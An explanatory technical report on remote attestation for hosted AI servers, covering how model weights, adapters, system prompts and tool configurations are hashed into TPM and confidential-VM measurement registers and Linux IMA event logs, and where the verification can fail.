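# Recording AI model weights, servers and prompts in measurement registers and event logs

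## Measurements, signed reports and the parts of an AI server

In remote attestation, a computer provides evidence about its hardware and software to someone who cannot inspect it. Firmware and software hash pieces of code and data as the machine loads them, and store the results where later software cannot rewrite them. A chip signs the stored values, and a remote party checks the signature and compares the values with the ones it expects. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general account of the subject, gives the example of a bank that refuses to transact with any system not known to be in a good state.

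The operator of a hosted AI model can use the same procedure to show a customer which weights, server code and instructions the machine loaded. Otherwise the customer has to trust the operator. The cryptography is standard, and most of the difficulty is in hashing the right files at the right moment and recording each hash where the signature covers it.

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length, whether a ten-word prompt or a file of several gigabytes, into a short string of fixed length called a digest. SHA-256 produces 32 bytes and SHA-384 produces 48. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A digest can therefore identify a model's weights without revealing them. A measurement is a digest of code or data that someone computes in order to report it to someone else.

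### An agent server and its files

Consider a server that runs an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools such as a search engine or a code runner. Several files and texts shape how this agent behaves, and the machine reads them at different moments:

- The inference server binary is the program that runs the model. The operating system reads it when it starts the service, shortly after boot.
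- Eight weight files together hold the model's learned numbers. The inference server reads them next, before it accepts any request.
- The tokenizer contains the rules for cutting text into the units that the model processes. The inference server reads it during the same start-up.
- The adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for one task. This server reads it right after the main weights, though other servers wait until a request first needs it.
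- The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions. The agent software reads it when the first session opens.
- The tool configuration lists the tools that the model may call. The agent software reads it together with the system prompt.

An operator can edit the system prompt and the tool configuration while the server is running, and nothing has to restart.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a working server with similar parts. The service binary is in a read-only file system inside the machine's boot image. A loader then checks the base weights, tokenizer, configuration files and adapter as it loads each one into memory.

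That server also shows why small files need digests as much as large ones do. Its adapter uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that leaves a layer's original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction. For an input h, the layer computes Wh + λB(Ah), where A and B are small matrices and λ is a scale factor. The adapter has 392 such matrices across 28 layers, with λ set to 2. Setting λ to 0 disables the adapter without changing a byte of any matrix. A customer with digests of the matrices but not of the scale setting therefore cannot tell the specialised model from the base model.

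Prompts and tools need checking too. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares an agent's model, its approved tools and the SHA-256 digest of its system prompt with stored values just before each run, and blocks the run if anything doesn't match. These comparisons happen inside one process and involve no signed report. According to the paper, a signature would add nothing because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement, but on a rented server there usually is such a party.

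### The host as adversary

Many AI services run in virtual machines on hardware that belongs to someone else. A program on the host, the hypervisor, creates these virtual machines ("guests") and gives them memory, disks and a network. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can also read and alter everything in the guest's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM, the processor encrypts the guest's memory and blocks or detects the host's attempts to change it. The two most relevant designs here are AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX.

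The host still has considerable power over the guest. According to *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao), Linux developers assume that a misbehaving host chooses the firmware, kernel and kernel command line with which the guest starts, and controls all data travelling between the guest and its disks or network. The host can also starve the guest of resources or shut it down, but the threat model excludes denial of service because no design can force a host to keep a machine running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) adds that the hypervisor can pause, copy and migrate the guest at will.

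On the agent server, the host can therefore replace the fifth weight file on the virtual disk, supply last month's adapter, or boot the guest with altered settings. It can also return the correct bytes when the guest reads a file to hash it and different bytes when the guest reads the file again to load it. If the processor works as designed, the host cannot alter the weights once they are in protected memory.

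Asad and colleagues state that a customer of SEV-SNP still trusts AMD, the guest's own code, and whoever has physical custody of the machine. Researchers have shown practical attacks by people with physical access, such as TEE.Fail and Battering RAM, which fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model. In a public cloud, the company with custody of the hardware usually also runs the hypervisor, so the customer relies on that company for physical security while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator.

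Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the confidential VM offerings of the leading cloud providers and found that all the major providers keep control over critical parts of the software that the customer has to trust. The textbook adversary model helps in working out what a register can prove, but it poorly describes the protection that a particular cloud contract provides.

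Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the provider of the hardware, each of whom would prefer not to have to trust the other two. A user who sends private documents to the agent server may suspect the AI company that wrote the guest software at least as much as the cloud that hosts it. Encrypted memory does not protect the user from the guest software itself. The user needs to know which program is running and have some reason to trust it, such as published source code and a build process that anyone can repeat to get the same binary.

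### Hash, record, sign, send, compare

Attestation systems differ in their details, but they follow much the same sequence.

The sequence starts with software that reads a file and computes its digest. The identity of that software matters because protected storage does not fetch anything itself. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip with its own registers, relies on another component to supply the values. If that component supplies a false digest, the chip will store it. The usual remedy is a chain in which each layer measures the next one before starting it. Read-only firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can measure an application. *Attestable Audit* (2026) extends the chain to the model. The signed evidence covers an open-source inference server, the server hashes the weights it has loaded,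 and the verifier trusts the weight digest because it has already checked the server's code.

Next, the software records the digest in a measurement register, a piece of protected storage that it can read but cannot set to a value of its choice. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes two rules for such registers. If a register holds a single event, such as the launch of a virtual machine, trusted hardware or firmware writes the value once, and it stays fixed for the life of the machine. If a register covers many events, software can only extend it, which means replacing its value with a hash of the old value joined to the new digest. According to *Measurement Registers* in the Linux kernel documentation, writing to a register typically extends it.

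Extension lets one 48-byte register cover all eight weight files and everything else that the server loads, but nobody can recover the individual digests from the result. The guest therefore also keeps an event log, an ordered list of what it measured, in ordinary memory. A verifier replays the log to compute what the register should contain, then compares the result with the signed value. The log needs no special protection, because deleting or altering a measurement in it would make the two values differ.

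On request, the hardware or firmware then signs the register values and some other fields with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer through certificates. The signed statement is called a quote, though AMD calls its version an attestation report. The guest sends the quote, the log and any certificates to the verifier, the party that checks them. The verifier may be the customer or a service whose result the customer accepts, such as Intel Trust Authority.

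The last step is comparison, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces to checking whether the signature is valid, whether the measurement matches a trusted manifest (a file listing the expected digests), and whether the quote is fresh. A valid signature proves that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, as Asad and colleagues note, but the verifier still has to check the contents because the hardware will also sign the digest of a sabotaged program.

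So the verifier needs a source of expected values. For openly published weights, anyone can compute them by downloading and hashing the files. For secret weights, an outsider can use a bare digest only to check whether the model is the same one as before. *Attestable Audit* offers a partial solution that lets the verifier learn something about the model without seeing it. An auditing program running in a confidential VM tests the secret model and issues a certificate that ties the weight digest to a result, such as a score for resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the model's input).

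### Nonces and freshness

A quote is data that the host can copy. Suppose the agent server ran the approved model last month and somebody saved a quote from that time. The quote's signature is still valid today, whatever the machine is running now.

To rule this out, the verifier sends the guest a nonce, an unpredictable value generated for each exchange. The guest passes the nonce to the signing hardware, which includes it in the quote. If the quote contains the right nonce, the verifier knows that the hardware signed it after the nonce was sent. A signed timestamp would serve the same purpose, but Birkholz and colleagues observe that many protected environments have no internal clock, and the host controls any clock outside the guest.

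A signed report can be fresh in this sense even if it contains old values, because a new nonce requires a new signature but does not require anyone to collect the other values again (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, 2026). Hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights for each request would be impractical, so AI servers have a strong reason to reuse old values. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once, at start-up, and uses that measurement for every later inference.

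If the agent server starts on Monday and a customer sends a nonce on Friday, the quote is signed on Friday but contains the digest of the weights taken on Monday. That digest is still accurate as long as the weights have stayed unchanged in protected memory. But if the operator changed the system prompt on Wednesday and no software measured the new version, the quote would pass the freshness check and still contain the old prompt's digest.

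### Four places for a hash

A signed report can contain a digest in four places, each with rules that determine which of the server's files it suits. The entries below draw on AMD's firmware specification for SEV-SNP, the Linux kernel documentation (2025) for Intel TDX, and Google Cloud's overview.

| Place | Who writes it | When | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch digest (AMD's MEASUREMENT, Intel's MRTD) | The processor's security firmware, by hashing the initial memory contents that the host supplies | During launch, before the guest runs | No |
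| Field set by the host (AMD's HOST_DATA, Intel's MRCONFIGID and two similar fields) | The host | At launch | No |
| Runtime register (Intel's RTMR0 to RTMR3, or the registers of a software TPM) | Guest firmware, kernel or programs, by extending it | At any time while the guest runs | Yes, but only by extension |
| Report data (64 bytes on both) | Guest software | At each request for a report | Yes, freely, with each new report |

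The launch digest is the hardest of these measurements to tamper with, but it covers the least of an AI server. It includes the inference server binary if the operator packs it into the initial memory image. It normally does not cover the weights, because the server reads them later from a disk or a network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that receives encrypted weights after it has started, so that one program can serve many models. Those models then all run under the same launch digest.

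The field is useful even though the host, which is the adversary here, fills it in, because the host must commit to a value before the guest starts. If the field holds the digest of a manifest, guest software can refuse any file that does not match the manifest, and the verifier can see in the signed report which manifest the host chose. A verifier that compares this digest with the expected one will detect a host that supplied a different manifest.

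Runtime registers suit files that are loaded one after another, such as the eight weight files, the tokenizer and the adapter. How well the registers are protected depends on where they are kept. The Intel TDX module keeps its registers where the host cannot access them. AMD's report has no runtime register, so Google Cloud's SEV-SNP machines use a software TPM managed by the host's hypervisor. This gives much weaker assurance to a verifier who distrusts the host.

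Report data is the most flexible place to record a value, but its 64 bytes fill quickly. According to Asad and colleagues, it commonly holds a nonce, the digest of an encryption key that ties a network connection to the guest, or the digest of a longer manifest. A 32-byte nonce and one SHA-256 digest take up all the space, so a guest with more to report has to hash several items together and send the originals alongside. Guest software can put anything in this field, so a verifier should believe the contents only if the launch digest and the registers identify software it trusts.

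Report data also keeps no history. Suppose the operator of the agent server swaps the system prompt at noon and restores it at one o'clock, and the guest software measures every prompt it reads. A runtime register will show both changes in any quote signed that evening. If the software instead puts only the current prompt's digest in the report data, the evening report will match the morning's except for the nonce.

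## TPM registers and log replay, from the early 2000s

The TPM introduced registers that software can only extend. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, working as the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, released the first public version of its specification in August 2000. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body formed in 2003, took over the work. In TPM specifications, a measurement register is called a platform configuration register, or PCR.

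### Why a few registers and a log outside the chip

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCPA Main Specification* (2002) presents the design as a solution to a memory problem. A machine may measure many files, some of which change while it runs, so new values keep arriving. The chip can't easily identify which program sent a value. If a new value could replace an old one, malicious software could overwrite the digest that reveals its presence with the digest of something harmless. If the chip kept every value separately, nobody could predict how much memory it would need.

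The designers therefore made each register summarise a sequence of measurements instead of storing individual values. The details go into the event log, which can grow too large for the chip, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007). If an attacker deletes the log, the verifier cannot interpret the register value, so the overview advises implementers to keep copies of the log or be able to regenerate it.

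With very few registers, unrelated measurements end up in the same value, which is hard for a verifier to interpret, but each extra register makes the chip more expensive. A diagram in the 2002 specification shows eight registers. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles* (2003), written for version 1.2 of the TPM, requires at least 16. Typical TPMs now have 24, according to the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists the Linux components that use each register.

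A machine can still run bad software under this scheme. The 2007 overview allows a platform to enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it cannot misreport which state it was in.

### The extend rule

When software sends the TPM a digest for a particular register, the TPM computes

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings of bytes end to end. Most registers start at zero when the machine boots. TPM 1.2 used SHA-1, which gives 20-byte values, while TPM 2.0 supports a range of hash functions. Google Cloud's virtual machines keep three parallel sets of PCRs, called banks, which record the same measurements with SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-384.

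After three extensions with digests d1, d2 and d3, the register holds H(H(H(0 || d1) || d2) || d3).

Software cannot remove an entry. Suppose a malicious program's digest is d3, and the program tries to restore the value the register had after d2. The TPM has no command to set the value, so the program would have to find a digest x for which H(PCR_old || x) equals the earlier value. Nobody knows a practical way to do that for SHA-256. Osborn and Challener (2013) write that each PCR value represents a unique sequence of extensions, assuming that the hash function never maps two inputs to the same output. Different sequences with the same final value must exist, because there are more possible sequences than 32-byte values, but nobody knows a practical way to find them.

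The register's final value also depends on the order of measurements. Extending A and then B gives H(H(0 || A) || B), and the reverse order gives an unrelated value. This is a problem for models stored in several files, because measuring the same files in a different order changes the result.

Someone who has no log and no idea what the entries might be also can't learn anything useful about them from the register value. But hashing a prompt is a poor way to keep it secret, because an outsider may be able to guess it. If the last entry is the digest of a short system prompt and the outsider knows every other entry, they can hash likely prompts, compute the register value each would produce, and check for a match.

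### A toy register

The arithmetic is easier to follow with small numbers. The register below is insecure and serves only as an illustration. It holds a number from 0 to 96, starts at 0, and follows the rule

new = (10 × old + m) mod 97

where m stands in for a digest and "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. Let the weights have the digest 12, the inference server 45 and the system prompt 7. The first extension gives 12. The second gives 10 × 12 + 45 = 165, which leaves 68. The third gives 10 × 68 + 7 = 687, which leaves 8.

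| Order of extension | After the first | After the second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 12, server 45, prompt 7 | 12 | 68 | 8 |
| Server 45, weights 12, prompt 7 | 45 | 74 | 68 |
| Weights 12, server 45, changed prompt 9 | 12 | 68 | 10 |

Swapping the first two entries changes the final value from 8 to 68, even though the machine loaded exactly the same things. Changing the prompt gives 10. (The 68 that ends the second row also appears in the middle of the first. Such coincidences are common with 97 possible values and will not happen by accident with 2^256.)

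The toy example is insecure because anyone can solve its equation. After loading the changed prompt, which leaves the register at 10, an operator can extend it with 5. The register then holds the approved value, 8, because 10 × 10 + 5 = 105, which leaves a remainder of 8. A false log that lists 12, 45 and 7 will now match the register. With SHA-256, finding a value that produces the approved result would take about 2^256 attempts.

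Google Cloud publishes a similar calculation with real hashes. On one of its virtual machines, three events go into PCR 0: the firmware's version string, a code for the type of confidential computing in use, and a separator of four zero bytes. The SHA-256 value starts at zero and becomes 0c3684a7… after the first event, 509f590b… after the second, and a0b5ff33… after the third. The code on that machine is 1, for AMD's older SEV technology. The final value would be 50597a27… if the code were 4, for SEV-SNP.

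### Replaying a log

After a verifier sends a nonce and receives a quote, a log and some certificates, the order of its checks matters, because the machine's operator could have typed the log by hand. The verifier can't rely on the log until it confirms that the log matches the registers.

1. The verifier follows the certificates from the TPM's signing key to an issuer it trusts, checks the signature on the quote, and looks for its own nonce. If any of these checks fails, it stops.
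2. It creates a simulated copy of each register, sets it to the starting value, and goes through the log from the top. For each entry, it extends the simulated register that the entry names with the digest that the entry gives. It skips purely informational entries, which the machine never extended.
3. It compares the results with the quote. A TPM quote contains a single hash of the selected registers rather than their separate values. The verifier therefore joins its simulated values in numerical order, hashes them, and checks that the two hashes are equal.
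4. Only now does it read the entries and compare each digest with the ones it expects.

For the toy server, the verifier would replay 12, 45 and 7, get 8, and find the same value in the quote. It would then check that 7 is the digest of an approved prompt.

A busy server can fail this procedure even if nobody has tampered with it. In the protocol that the 2007 overview describes, software on the machine collects the log before the TPM signs the registers. If the agent server loads an adapter between those two steps, the quote will cover an extension that the log lacks. *Measured Boot, Secure Attestation & co, with systemd* (Poettering, 2024) lists next steps for systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, including a call that returns a quote with a matching snapshot of the log. A simpler remedy is to collect the log after the quote. The verifier then replays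 entries until the registers match and treats any later entries as unconfirmed.

If a machine always loads the same things in the same order, its owner can check a register without a log by recording its value once, while the machine is in a known-good state, and comparing later quotes with that value. Trzupek, in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, proposes this for hospital scanners that run AI diagnostic models. A regulator has cleared each of these devices in a fixed configuration, and many have a TPM but none of the newer confidential computing hardware. The method fails easily on systems that change more often. Google Cloud warns that a small software update or a change in load order produces a new value, and suggests basing rules on stable registers such as PCR 0 and PCR 7.

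After replaying the log, the verifier also needs a list of acceptable digests, which gets long when software comes from many suppliers. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification for TPM 2.0, describes an alternative: the machine records who signed a piece of code, so the verifier needs to know the signer rather than every release. Since reliable publishers sometimes sign code with security holes, the specification suggests recording both the signer and the details of the code when a verifier may need to reject particular versions. An operator who updates a model's adapters weekly could sign them and record them the same way.

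### What a match proves

If the TPM is genuine and the hash function is sound, a match between the replayed log and the register proves that the log lists, in order, the digests that software has extended into the register since its last reset.

The 2002 specification presumes that when the replayed log matches the register, the log's descriptions represent the components the machine actually ran. This doesn't follow from the extend rule, because only the digest enters the hash. The agent server's loader could extend the digest of last month's adapter, write "current adapter" next to it, and pass replay. Someone could also edit the description afterwards without affecting the register. Google Cloud warns people who write their own log parsers about an "EventType vulnerability" in common log formats. It is safer to identify a file by its digest and treat the label as a hint.

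Even an accurate log entry may cover less than its register's description suggests. The UAPI Group's registry describes the main contents of PCR 0 as the firmware's executable code. But on Google Cloud's machines, the firmware entry in PCR 0 is a hash of the text "GCE Virtual Firmware v2", so two different builds with the same version number would produce the same value. On Google's SEV-SNP and TDX machines, the processor's security firmware separately hashes the firmware binary into the launch digest, which a verifier has to use to check the binary itself.

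Replay cannot show that the log is complete. If the agent software reads its tool configuration without hashing it, the log has no entry for that file and the replayed values still match the registers. Replay also cannot show that the machine used a logged file, because a program can extend a register with the digest of weights that it never loads. On both points, the verifier has to rely on the measuring software, whose own digest should appear earlier in the log.

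An event that appears once in the log may have happened more than once. The TPM 1.2 rules let measuring software leave out some repeated events where the specification for that type of machine permits it, for example to avoid wearing out the chip by recording every sleep and wake.

### Which registers are left for applications

On a Linux PC or server, other software already uses most of the 24 registers. The UAPI Group's registry covers PCRs 0 to 15, and *PCR Boot Events*, in the documentation for the VPN program strongSwan, gives the standard uses of PCRs 16 and 23.

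| PCR | Main user | What goes in | When it can be reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Firmware | Firmware code and settings, boot loader, partition table, Secure Boot state | At restart |
| 8–9 | GRUB boot loader, Linux kernel, systemd | Boot commands, files read during boot, initial file system | At restart |
| 10 | Linux IMA | A running record of measured files | At restart |
| 11–13 | systemd | Kernel image, boot phases, kernel command line, system extensions | At restart |
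| 14 | shim boot loader | Extra certificates and hashes for Secure Boot | At restart |
| 15 | systemd | Machine ID, disk encryption key, file system identity | At restart |
| 16 | Debugging | Anything | At any time, by software |
| 17–22 | Dynamic launch | Code started by a special processor instruction after boot | At a dynamic launch, with some resets left to the launched code |
| 23 | Applications | Anything | At any time, by software |

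The reset rule makes PCR 23 a weak place to record model weights, though it looks like the natural one. Suppose the toy server loads the changed prompt and its register reaches 10. A program with access to the TPM then resets the register to 0 and extends it with 12, 45 and 7. The register now holds 8, and the matching log contains no trace of the changed prompt. This time the operator did not have to solve an equation. PCR 23 is useful only if the verifier already trusts every program on the machine that can send commands to the TPM.

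The alternative is to share a register that only a restart can clear, which the registry discourages for good reasons. Software often encrypts a disk key so that the TPM will release it only when chosen PCRs hold expected values. If the agent server extended PCR 11 with each new adapter, a key tied to PCR 11 could become unavailable. Also, when two programs extend one register but keep separate logs, neither log replays correctly alone, and the verifier has to work out how the entries interleaved.

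An unused register is also a risk. If the firmware makes no measurements, a program running much later could extend the digests of an approved firmware into the empty PCR 0 to imitate a good boot. To prevent this, a systemd service extends the word "os-separator" into PCRs 0 to 7, 9 and 12 to 14 as soon as ordinary programs can access the TPM. Log entries after that word did not come from the firmware.

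### Extra registers in the TPM's storage

Poettering said in 2024 that there are too few PCRs and that all the available ones have assigned uses. His solution uses NV indexes, the numbered slots in the TPM's general-purpose storage. A slot can be set so that software can only extend it, like a PCR. systemd calls such a slot an NvPCR and refers to it by name rather than by number.

systemd's current documentation defines four of them:

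- "hardware" records the machine's product identifier.
- "cryptsetup" records how the machine unlocked each encrypted disk.
- "verity" records the root hash of each disk image that systemd activates under dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes.
- "login" records which users have logged in since boot.

Application developers have more options than the table of PCRs shows. The verity register can already cover model weights if the operator ships them in a dm-verity image, because systemd records the root hash before activating the image. An operator can also define another register in a short configuration file and extend it with the systemd-pcrextend tool.

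Unlike ordinary PCRs, NV indexes have a serious weakness because anyone with access to the TPM can delete an index and recreate it, which resets it to zero. To close this gap, systemd extends PCR 9 early in the boot with each NvPCR's TPM name, a hash of the index's attributes and access rules. It also sets those rules to allow the first write to a new index only during the initial stage of the boot, which the TPM enforces by checking PCR 11.

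If an attacker deletes an NvPCR and recreates it with the same rules, the TPM rejects the first write because boot is over. If they recreate it with looser rules, its TPM name changes and no longer matches the one in PCR 9. A verifier therefore has to check PCR 9 and PCR 11 before trusting an NvPCR. It also needs a separate signed statement of the NvPCR's value, since an ordinary TPM quote covers only PCRs.

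The feature is available but still maturing. KDE's bug report *TPM issues in systemd-259 (slow boot, boot failures on some hardware)* includes a start-up log in which the two services that set up the TPM took about 7.3 seconds of a 13-second boot. TPM space is also limited, so systemd now gives each NvPCR a priority and, if the TPM runs out of room, skips the least important ones and continues. An AI operator who depends on a custom register should check that it exists on each type of machine, and the verifier should reject a server where it is missing.

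### Virtual TPMs

The TPM 2.0 specification allows a TPM to run on the main processor in a special mode instead of on a separate chip, as long as its state is separate from the system it reports on. A virtual TPM, or vTPM, provides the same commands entirely in software, with one instance for each virtual machine. According to Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024), this software usually runs in the hypervisor.

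The extend rule and log replay work the same way for a vTPM as for a hardware TPM. No command lets guest software set a vTPM's register directly, so a quote can still reveal that a guest's owner has loaded the wrong model. But the registers are ordinary variables in the hypervisor's memory, so whoever controls the hypervisor can write any value into them and have the vTPM sign it. Google Cloud states that it controls both the vTPM and the firmware that takes the first measurements on its software-attested machines. Google's own certificate authority also certifies the signing key, so the customer has to trust Google for the whole chain.

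A vTPM gives useful evidence to a hospital that trusts a large cloud company but not the start-up that runs a chatbot on it. A customer who wants protection from the cloud company would need the vTPM to run inside memory that the processor protects from the hypervisor, with a signing key that the processor's own report authenticates.

### BlindLlama, 2023

BlindLlama was an early attempt to use PCRs for a language model server. Mithril Security, a start-up, offered access to Llama 2 70B, an openly published model from Meta, and wanted customers to be able to check that its staff could not read their prompts. Huynh announced the project in *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability* while it was still in alpha. Mithril Security's *Welcome to BlindLlama!* lists an alpha release, marked "not attestable", as expected in the week ending 8 September 2023.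 A version with working attestation was to follow in the week ending 6 October.

Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* describes a design in which the server extended PCRs with hashes of the inference server's code, the model weights and its TLS certificate, in addition to the usual boot measurements. The certificate identifies the server when a customer opens an encrypted connection. The customer's software checked the signing key, the quote and the hashes before it sent any prompt. It compared the boot registers with fixed values and replayed an event log to check the application's registers.

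The certificate hash in the quote prevents a relay attack, in which an attacker's server fetches a valid quote from a genuine BlindLlama machine, passes it to the customer as its own, and reads everything the customer then sends. The customer's software can check the hash against the certificate on its connection and disconnect if they don't match.

The launch announcement states that the cloud provider endorsed the TPM's signature, but the technical documentation warns that Microsoft's Azure cloud provided no signed endorsement for the signing key. Without one, a customer cannot distinguish a key inside an Azure vTPM from a key generated on a laptop, whose owner could use it to sign any register values. The measurements were sensible, but at that stage customers still had to trust Mithril Security to rely on them, and the design aimed to remove that need.

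A second version changed what the customer checks. According to Mithril Security's instructions, PCR 4 covers the kernel and initial file system, while PCRs 12 and 13 must be zero to show that nobody added kernel options or system extensions. The inference server and the weights are on a separate read-only disk with a single dm-verity root hash. The customer no longer needs separate digests for the code and the weights, but changing either produces a new root hash, and the operator must then publish a new expected value.

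## Linux IMA and the measurement of files, from 2004

Firmware and boot loaders finish their measurements before an AI server opens its weights, tokenizer and prompts. Linux can continue the record with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). This part of the kernel hashes files as programs open or run them, lists the digests in a log, and extends a TPM register. Sailer, Zhang, Jaeger and van Doorn, then at IBM, published the design in 2004. Linux has included IMA since version 2.6.30 in 2009 (Bohling, Mueller and colleagues, *Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture*, 2020).

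IMA appeals to AI operators mainly because the kernel measures files without any change to the inference server. But the kernel can't distinguish a weight file from any other large file, so the operator has to write rules that select the weight files.

IMA has a separate feature, appraisal, that can refuse access to a file whose signature or stored hash is wrong. Measurement alone never blocks access, according to *Policy Syntax* in the IMA documentation. A server that only measures files will load sabotaged weights, and the verifier will find out later from the log.

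### From opening a file to extending PCR 10

Suppose the agent server opens its fifth weight file. The kernel source file *ima_main.c*, by Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues, contains most of what happens next:

1. Before the server gets access to the file, the kernel calls a function in IMA, known as a hook. IMA ignores everything except regular files, so pipes, network connections and devices drop out here.
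2. IMA searches its policy, a list of rules, for the first measurement rule that matches. If no rule matches, the server gets the file and the log stays as it was.
3. IMA checks whether another program has the file open for writing, since the contents could then change during hashing.
4. If IMA has already measured the file and has seen no change since, it skips the remaining work.
5. Otherwise it reads and hashes the whole file.
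6. It builds a log entry from the digest and the file name, and appends the entry to a list in kernel memory.
7. It extends PCR 10 with a hash of that entry, and the server gets the file.

The server waits while IMA hashes each weight file. At a reading speed of 2 gigabytes per second, a 20-gigabyte file takes 10 seconds to hash, and eight such files opened one after another take 80 seconds.

Running a program involves the same steps, starting from a different hook. Linux also protects programs by refusing to run a file that someone has open for writing, and refusing to open a running program's file for writing. Sailer and colleagues note in the source code that the measured program is therefore the one that runs. Linux doesn't protect weights this way, so another program can open them for writing while the inference server is using them, and a measurement rule can only record that this happened.

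### A policy for the agent server

Assume that the operator keeps the weights, tokenizer, adapter, system prompt and tool configuration together on one filesystem. Four rules then cover most of the server:

```
measure func=BPRM_CHECK
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=3f1c2a90-5b7e-4d21-9c64-0a8be7d5f210
measure func=POLICY_CHECK
```

The first rule measures each program, including the inference server binary, just before it runs. The second measures files that a program maps into memory as executable code, mostly shared libraries. The third measures every file that any program opens for reading on the filesystem with that identifier (invented for this example). The fourth measures policy files loaded later.

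The second rule normally misses the weights, although many inference servers map weight files into memory instead of copying them. When a file is mapped, its bytes appear in the program's memory, and the kernel fetches each part from disk when the program first needs it. According to the IMA documentation, the rule's hook triggers when a file "is mmapped into memory", but the kernel code runs the check only if the program asks for permission to execute the mapped bytes. A server normally maps weights as read-only data, without asking for that permission. The third rule covers them because a program has to open a file before it can map it.

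The caret in the third rule is also necessary, because `MAY_READ` matches a file opened only for reading, while `^MAY_READ` also matches one opened for both reading and writing. Without the caret, IMA would not measure the weights if a loader requested write access too.

IMA rules cannot name a path such as `/models`, since the same file can have several paths. The operator can narrow a rule in other ways:

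- `fsuuid` selects one filesystem, which works well if the models have their own disk.
- `uid` selects the account of the program that opens the file.
- `obj_type` selects a security label that the operator has attached to the files through SELinux, Linux's labelling system. This suits weights that share a disk with databases or log files.

Standard log entries don't identify the program that opened a file, so a nightly backup that reads an unused model produces the same kind of entry as the inference server loading it. A rule applies only when all its conditions are met, so the third rule could be narrowed by adding the inference server's account number. An entry would then show that a program running under that account opened the file, though not which program.

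Custom rules are better than the built-in policy for measuring model weights. Bohling and colleagues describe the standard measurement policy, `tcb`, as covering programs, executable mappings, kernel modules and files that the root user reads. An inference server that runs under an ordinary account, which is good security practice, can therefore read all eight weight files without IMA measuring them. The policy also excludes tmpfs, a filesystem kept in memory, where an operator might put weights for speed.

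When a server is written in Python, the first rule measures the interpreter as it starts but not the server's source files, which the interpreter reads as data. To measure those files too, the operator can put them on the filesystem that the third rule covers.

A verifier therefore has to know which policy was active, because a second adapter's absence from the log is informative only if a rule would have recorded it. A `POLICY_CHECK` rule can measure later policy files, but not the policy that introduces it. On machines that don't require signed policies, someone with sufficient privileges can also write rules straight into the kernel. Bravi (2026) closed this gap with two changes that entered the IMA development tree on 4 August 2026. One records any text written to the policy interface, even if the kernel rejects it, and the other records the full policy when it takes effect. On older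 kernels, a signed policy is the safer choice. Red Hat's *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem* covers policies signed with an operator's own key.

### One log entry, field by field

Each measurement becomes one line in the readable version of the log. For the fifth weight file it might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
10 7be41d… ima-ng sha256:c09a52… /models/weights-5-of-8.safetensors
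```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `10` | The PCR that IMA extended |
| `7be41d…` | The template hash, a hash of the entry's own contents |
| `ima-ng` | The template, which determines what the entry contains |
| `sha256:c09a52…` | The hash function and the digest of the whole file |
| `/models/weights-5-of-8.safetensors` | The path through which the program reached the file |

The verifier compares `c09a52…` with the expected digest of the fifth weight file.

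IMA extends PCR 10 with a hash of the template data, not with the file digest itself. For `ima-ng`, the template data consists of the file digest, the name of the hash function and the file name, together with their lengths. The file name is harder to forge than the descriptions in many boot logs, because replay fails if someone edits the name in the log afterwards. The name still proves little about the contents, since an operator can save any model under any name. *IMA Event Log*, part of the IMA documentation, adds that the path may be a link to a file stored elsewhere.

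The template hash in the log is normally a 20-byte SHA-1 value, even if the TPM signs its SHA-256 registers. To extend a SHA-256 register, Linux either pads the SHA-1 value with 12 zero bytes or hashes the template data again with SHA-256. A verifier has to know which method the kernel uses, and should prefer the second, because researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

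Other templates add fields. For example, `ima-sig` adds the file's signature if it has one, which suits adapters that the operator signs and updates often.

The first entry in the log is the boot aggregate, a hash of PCRs 0 to 9 rather than of a file. A verifier that has checked the boot registers can recompute this hash and confirm that the log belongs to the same boot.

### Files already seen and files still being written

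A log with an entry for every read of every file would be unusable, so IMA marks each file it measures and skips that file until its contents change. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, it also keeps a table of the hashes it has recorded so that it doesn't add the same measurement twice.

Because of the table, the log does not show that a file has changed back to an earlier version. Suppose the operator replaces the system prompt file at noon and restores the original at one o'clock, and the agent software opens the file after each change. IMA adds an entry for the noon version but not for the restored version, because that entry would be identical to the morning's. The log then contains the digests of both prompts but does not show which one is in use.

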